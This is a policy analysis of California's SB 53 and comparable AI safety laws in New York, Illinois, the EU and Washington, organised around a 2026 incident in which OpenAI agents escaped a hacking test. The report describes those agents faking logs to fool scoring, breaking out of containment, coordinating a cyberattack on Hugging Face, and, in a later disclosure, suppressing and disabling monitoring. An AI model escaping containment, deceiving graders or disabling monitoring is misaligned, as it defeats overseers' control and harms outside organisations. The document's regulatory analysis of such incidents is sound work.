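Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Tampering with model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody was, so neither applied, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models. No catastrophic risk had materialised either, since access to five datasets is far below the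 scale that SB 53 requires.

The case for reporting depends on the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This kind does not require injury or damage.

The faked logs look like deception, but the agents may have meant to fool the test's scoring rather than the people monitoring the test. Escaping from a test environment may be alarming, but it is not in itself deceptive.

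KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is doubtful. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED also reported that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test with the filters off encourages a model to get around any obstacle. But that argument would extend the exclusion to almost any security test that went wrong, and those are among the events a regulator would most want to know about.

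Cal OES has a better argument under the condition that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and what they took was of limited value. An official could reasonably doubt that this demonstrated a materially higher chance of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But the condition concerns the risk an incident reveals, even if it does little harm. Hundreds of agents had coordinated a cyberattack without human direction, one of the dangers the Legislature listed. SB 53 gives no method for deciding when an increase in risk is material.

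Cal OES has said little publicly about how it reached its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but does not address the deception question. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, including the evidence about faked logs. The incident may well have been reportable. A court could reasonably decide either way, but none will unless the Attorney General sues OpenAI for failing to report.

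A later disclosure could test the law more clearly. In early October, OpenAI said it had discovered that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

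### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several grounds for reporting. Its final text largely supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", which included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. The increase in risk could come from a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or from a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face incident fairly well. SB 1047 did not require deception for an incident to be reportable, and it had no exclusion for evaluations.

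But OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not demonstrably increase the risk of harm on that scale, the same difficulty that arises under SB 53. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain.

It is much harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the state could by now have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put California's AI policy about two years ahead of where it is. Auditors might have questioned OpenAI's containment, but they might also have missed the weakness, as OpenAI's own staff did. The shutdown mechanism required by the bill would have helped only once someone at OpenAI realised what was happening, and Hugging Face noticed before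 OpenAI did.

### Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more

Anthropic had changed its position before the incident. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so quickly. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal had not included outside assessment or a government power to stop a release.

Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) proposes both. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

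Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and be able to ask about safeguards. It would then publish its own assessment, including any disagreement with the company. OpenAI's investigators in August had no comparable freedom. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature market for such evaluators yet, and that companies might shop around for lenient ones. To prevent such shopping, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

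Anthropic is less definite about how the government should block dangerous models. One option would let an agency prohibit further releases if a developer skipped the required reports, its evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency might have to ask a court to impose the ban, and it could not act on its own view of the risk. This would limit political misuse, but the agency would depend on the quality of the evaluations.

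The Hugging Face incident exposes two weaknesses in these proposals. First, a power to block deployment does little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Second, Anthropic largely copied its definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53. It usefully dropped the requirement that stolen weights lead to death or injury, but it kept the same test for deception, so the same argument about whether to report would have arisen under Anthropic's own definition a month after it published the framework.

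OpenAI made a narrower request on 21 August. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but now asked California to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

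That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover a model that deceived its own developer, disabled monitoring or escaped without affecting anyone else's systems. Regulators would also want to know about those events, preferably before a model reached another company's systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's concern that the extra requirements could protect OpenAI's lead, since it can absorb costs that its competitors cannot. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". How much the requirements would hurt smaller rivals depends on whether the monitoring duty would apply to every frontier developer or only to those above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

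Others still defended disclosure as the place to start, though by November few of its supporters argued that it was enough. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called mandated transparency the right starting point. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which calls SB 53 a critical first step. Its support for the law is not surprising, since several people who had helped to shape or explain SB 53 worked on it, including Singer and Cuéllar.

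### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The same day, OpenAI said that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Separately, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

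Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua reports that he brought the case under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

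Those older laws let Bonta ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, which SB 53's penalties do not. He also doesn't have to prove under them that the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident. But a case based on broad terms such as "unfair" and "nuisance" gives other developers less guidance than a clear safety rule would.

The most important allegation for SB 53 is Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is correct, California learned the full count through an investigation, after a victim had gone public, rather than through the reporting system it had created the year before. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but under the present definition the developer is the first to judge which ones matter, and Cal OES may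 never hear of the rest.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, which supports his point about the industry but also suggests that the reporting gap is not limited to OpenAI. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

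### California's next measures

In September, Newsom signed two bills on outside audits of AI, which Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. A developer can choose to hire one. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider the audit, but the audit does not settle who is liable. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems to register with the state from 2029 and to meet standards of independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

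Newsom went further on 18 September. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to post its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to recommend changes to existing AI safety law by 16 November 2026. The agency had to consider four ideas in particular:

- placing independent auditors inside the largest developers' labs;
- requiring outside verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
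- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include a "range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that developers had recently reported.

The last instruction implies that the existing definition was too narrow, or at least too uncertain to rely on. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 had been designed to change as threats evolved. That fairly describes the statute's yearly review, but the review covers only the definitions of models and developers.

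The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they call for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable successors without human input.

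These proposals would replace the central arrangement of SB 53, under which developers write their own rules and the state enforces those rules. For now they are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide what to do with them.

State senator Josh Becker announced what he called AI "pacing" legislation in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, a page dated 4 December. He introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December with Bonta as a sponsor. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill's limits as "speed limits" for AI.

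According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, and make it wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every three months.

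That would be a demanding job for an agency that publicly explained its Hugging Face decision in little more than a sentence. Setting a cap requires judging how fast AI research can safely go, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute which work counts as self-improvement. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that its supporters were still working out what the independent checks would cost.

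KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. None of these measures is law yet. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect sooner with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

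## How do other states, Washington and the European Union handle the same questions?

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that copy most of SB 53's definitions but set shorter deadlines, and Illinois also requires audits. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than SB 53 does. The Trump administration has been trying since 2025 to stop states from making such rules.

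### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The early text was closer to SB 1047. According to the National Law Review, it would have required developers to report critical failures of their technical controls and any theft, escape or accidental release of model weights. It would also have barred them from retaliating against employees who reported serious risks.

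Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that follows SB 53 almost line by line. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The replacement dropped the category that would probably have best fitted the Hugging Face incident, which happened a few months later.

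The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so putting off a formal finding does not delay the deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

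New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large frontier developers must file a statement with this office every two years, naming their main owners and contacts, and must pay a share of its costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California legislators could not tell in August 2026 whether anyone was complying with SB 53, but they could at least have seen from a public list who had registered.

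The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. This is close to what Anthropic wanted when it complained that regulators could not update SB 53. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But New York requires a developer to describe its precautions "in detail", and California's legislators removed similar words from SB 53. New York officials would therefore have a stronger basis for challenging a vague framework.

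The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this a missed opportunity. The omission seems to matter less because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be catastrophic. But New York lacks SB 53's requirement that large developers provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the employee who used it informed.

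### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

Under the Illinois bill, a large frontier developer must, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met the related disclosure rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence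 Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets developers require them to read the documents on company premises and take no copies.

California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York's removed one from RAISE. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiation in New York, heavily influenced by industry, before the removal. The technology industry also lobbied hard in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, which may be why Illinois kept its requirement.

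The audits test only whether a company kept promises it wrote itself. California's abandoned version would also have required auditors to point out passages in the company's framework that were too unclear to judge. Illinois doesn't require this in its audit reports, so a developer with a vague framework could still get a clean report.

In most other respects Illinois combines the two earlier laws, taking its whistleblower chapter from California and its 72-hour deadline, penalties and registration system from New York. It also bars its cities from regulating frontier models, which follows the same argument for uniform rules that the federal government makes against state regulation.

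Two other bills were still pending when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 closely resembles SB 53 and leaves outside audits optional. Michigan HB 4668 would require them, but would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would cover only developers that spend over $5 million on computing for a single model and over $100 million on all their models within a year. CSIS thinks these spending thresholds were meant to reach cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1. It described the Michigan bill as far from final approval and thought the audit requirement might not survive.

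### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, belongs in that group. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also designate models trained with less computation.

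According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic made none of the three models above 10^26, yet it has published a framework under SB 53.

The lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but may also cover too many harmless ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or let developers contest it quickly.

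That chapter belongs to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes well beyond disclosure. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and stop developing or selling a model whose risk exceeds that level. The company chooses the level but must justify its choice to the AI Office in a report that includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach such decisions, but does not require them to stop a release if the risk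 is unacceptable.

Most of this reporting is private. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Senator Scott Wiener was therefore largely right when he said in 2025 that SB 53 offered the public more than the European approach, although European regulators receive much more information than Californian ones.

The EU's list of risks is also longer. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

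Signatories also need independent outside experts to evaluate their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often while there are few such evaluators. Still, these evaluators examine the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks a company's conduct against its documents, so a developer could pass either check and fail the other.

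For serious incidents, the Code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

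The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but those powers won't cover models released before August 2025 until a year later. Officials can seek technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales. The higher figure applies, so a company with $20 billion in sales could face a fine of $600 million.

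| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25; smaller ones by designation |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
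| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of compliance | Evaluation of models under the Code, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Special chapter and general law | General law | Special chapter and general law | EU whistleblower directive; confidential reporting tool |
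| Main regulator | Cal OES; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency management agency; Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |

CSIS's comparison differs from the laws on two points. It gives SB 53's effective date as January 2027 instead of January 2026, and Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days instead of 72 hours.

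### The Hugging Face incident under EU law

Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under California's definition of a reportable incident. New York and Illinois copied that definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped.

Under the Code, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is injured and the model does not deceive its developer. OpenAI would have had five days to report the event after learning that its models were responsible.

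Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare) that the attack was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If only the unreleased model had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply. The Code covers a model's "entire lifecycle", including development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, it would leave a serious gap, because the most capable models are often unreleased.

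A second case shows that it is unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Europe's broader definition therefore does not guarantee that companies will file a report.

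The European Commission's AI Office can ask questions without first proving that an incident was reportable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, how they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In California, the Attorney General had to issue a subpoena to get comparable information.

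By late November the Commission was still gathering answers. Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to be ready to go further, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations.

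### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate removed it in July. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

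In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework. CSIS reports that the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

The order could not repeal SB 53. Under the Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and its legal force must come from the Constitution or a federal statute. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law through regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power. It can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows.

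The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Without a federal statute on frontier models, SB 53 has little federal legislation to conflict with. The task force could argue instead, as Andreessen Horowitz has, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. That would also be difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

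Preempting state AI laws requires Congress to act, and in March 2026 the White House sent it recommendations for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. The next month, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Officials then briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe".

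The order that followed in June set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to their models. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or signed new ones that spring. On 12 June the government also used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Washington was evidently willing to restrict particular models, but it imposed no general duty on developers to disclose risks or report incidents.

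Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. A bill that simply removes state rules will probably be harder to pass in the new Congress, but Trump can still veto stricter federal rules. Meanwhile, California is preparing to strengthen SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

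### One national rule or several state ones?

The argument for a national rule is that a few companies train frontier models and offer them nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for people who never elected its legislature. Federal agencies also have the national security expertise that Lehane cited in OpenAI's 2025 letter. Each new state law can add its own deadline, form and fee. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that the 72-hour rule creates "another unique state standard".

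The burden so far seems modest, though. A developer that discovered in 2027 that one of its models had caused a critical safety incident would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. All three would require the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, so the company could send nearly the same report to each. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) even says that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". That would change if more states chose their own definitions, as Michigan's bill does.

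CSIS argues for letting states experiment. It finds that the strictest proposals failed while moderate ones became law, and suggests that Congress build on the results. But these results mostly show which bills can survive lobbying, and they provide little evidence about which rules make models safer. States also learn less from one another when they copy the same text. All three states adopted the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident before the Hugging Face attack became public, and each must now decide whether to fix it. New York may be able to move fastest because its new office can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

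The content of a federal law matters more than whether there is one. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go beyond it, or it could adopt audits and incident reports itself, which would make things simpler for companies with little loss to the public. The White House's March proposal would have removed state duties when the main federal alternative was voluntary. It would also have ended the most useful current experiment, Illinois's compulsory audits, before the first audits begin in 2028.
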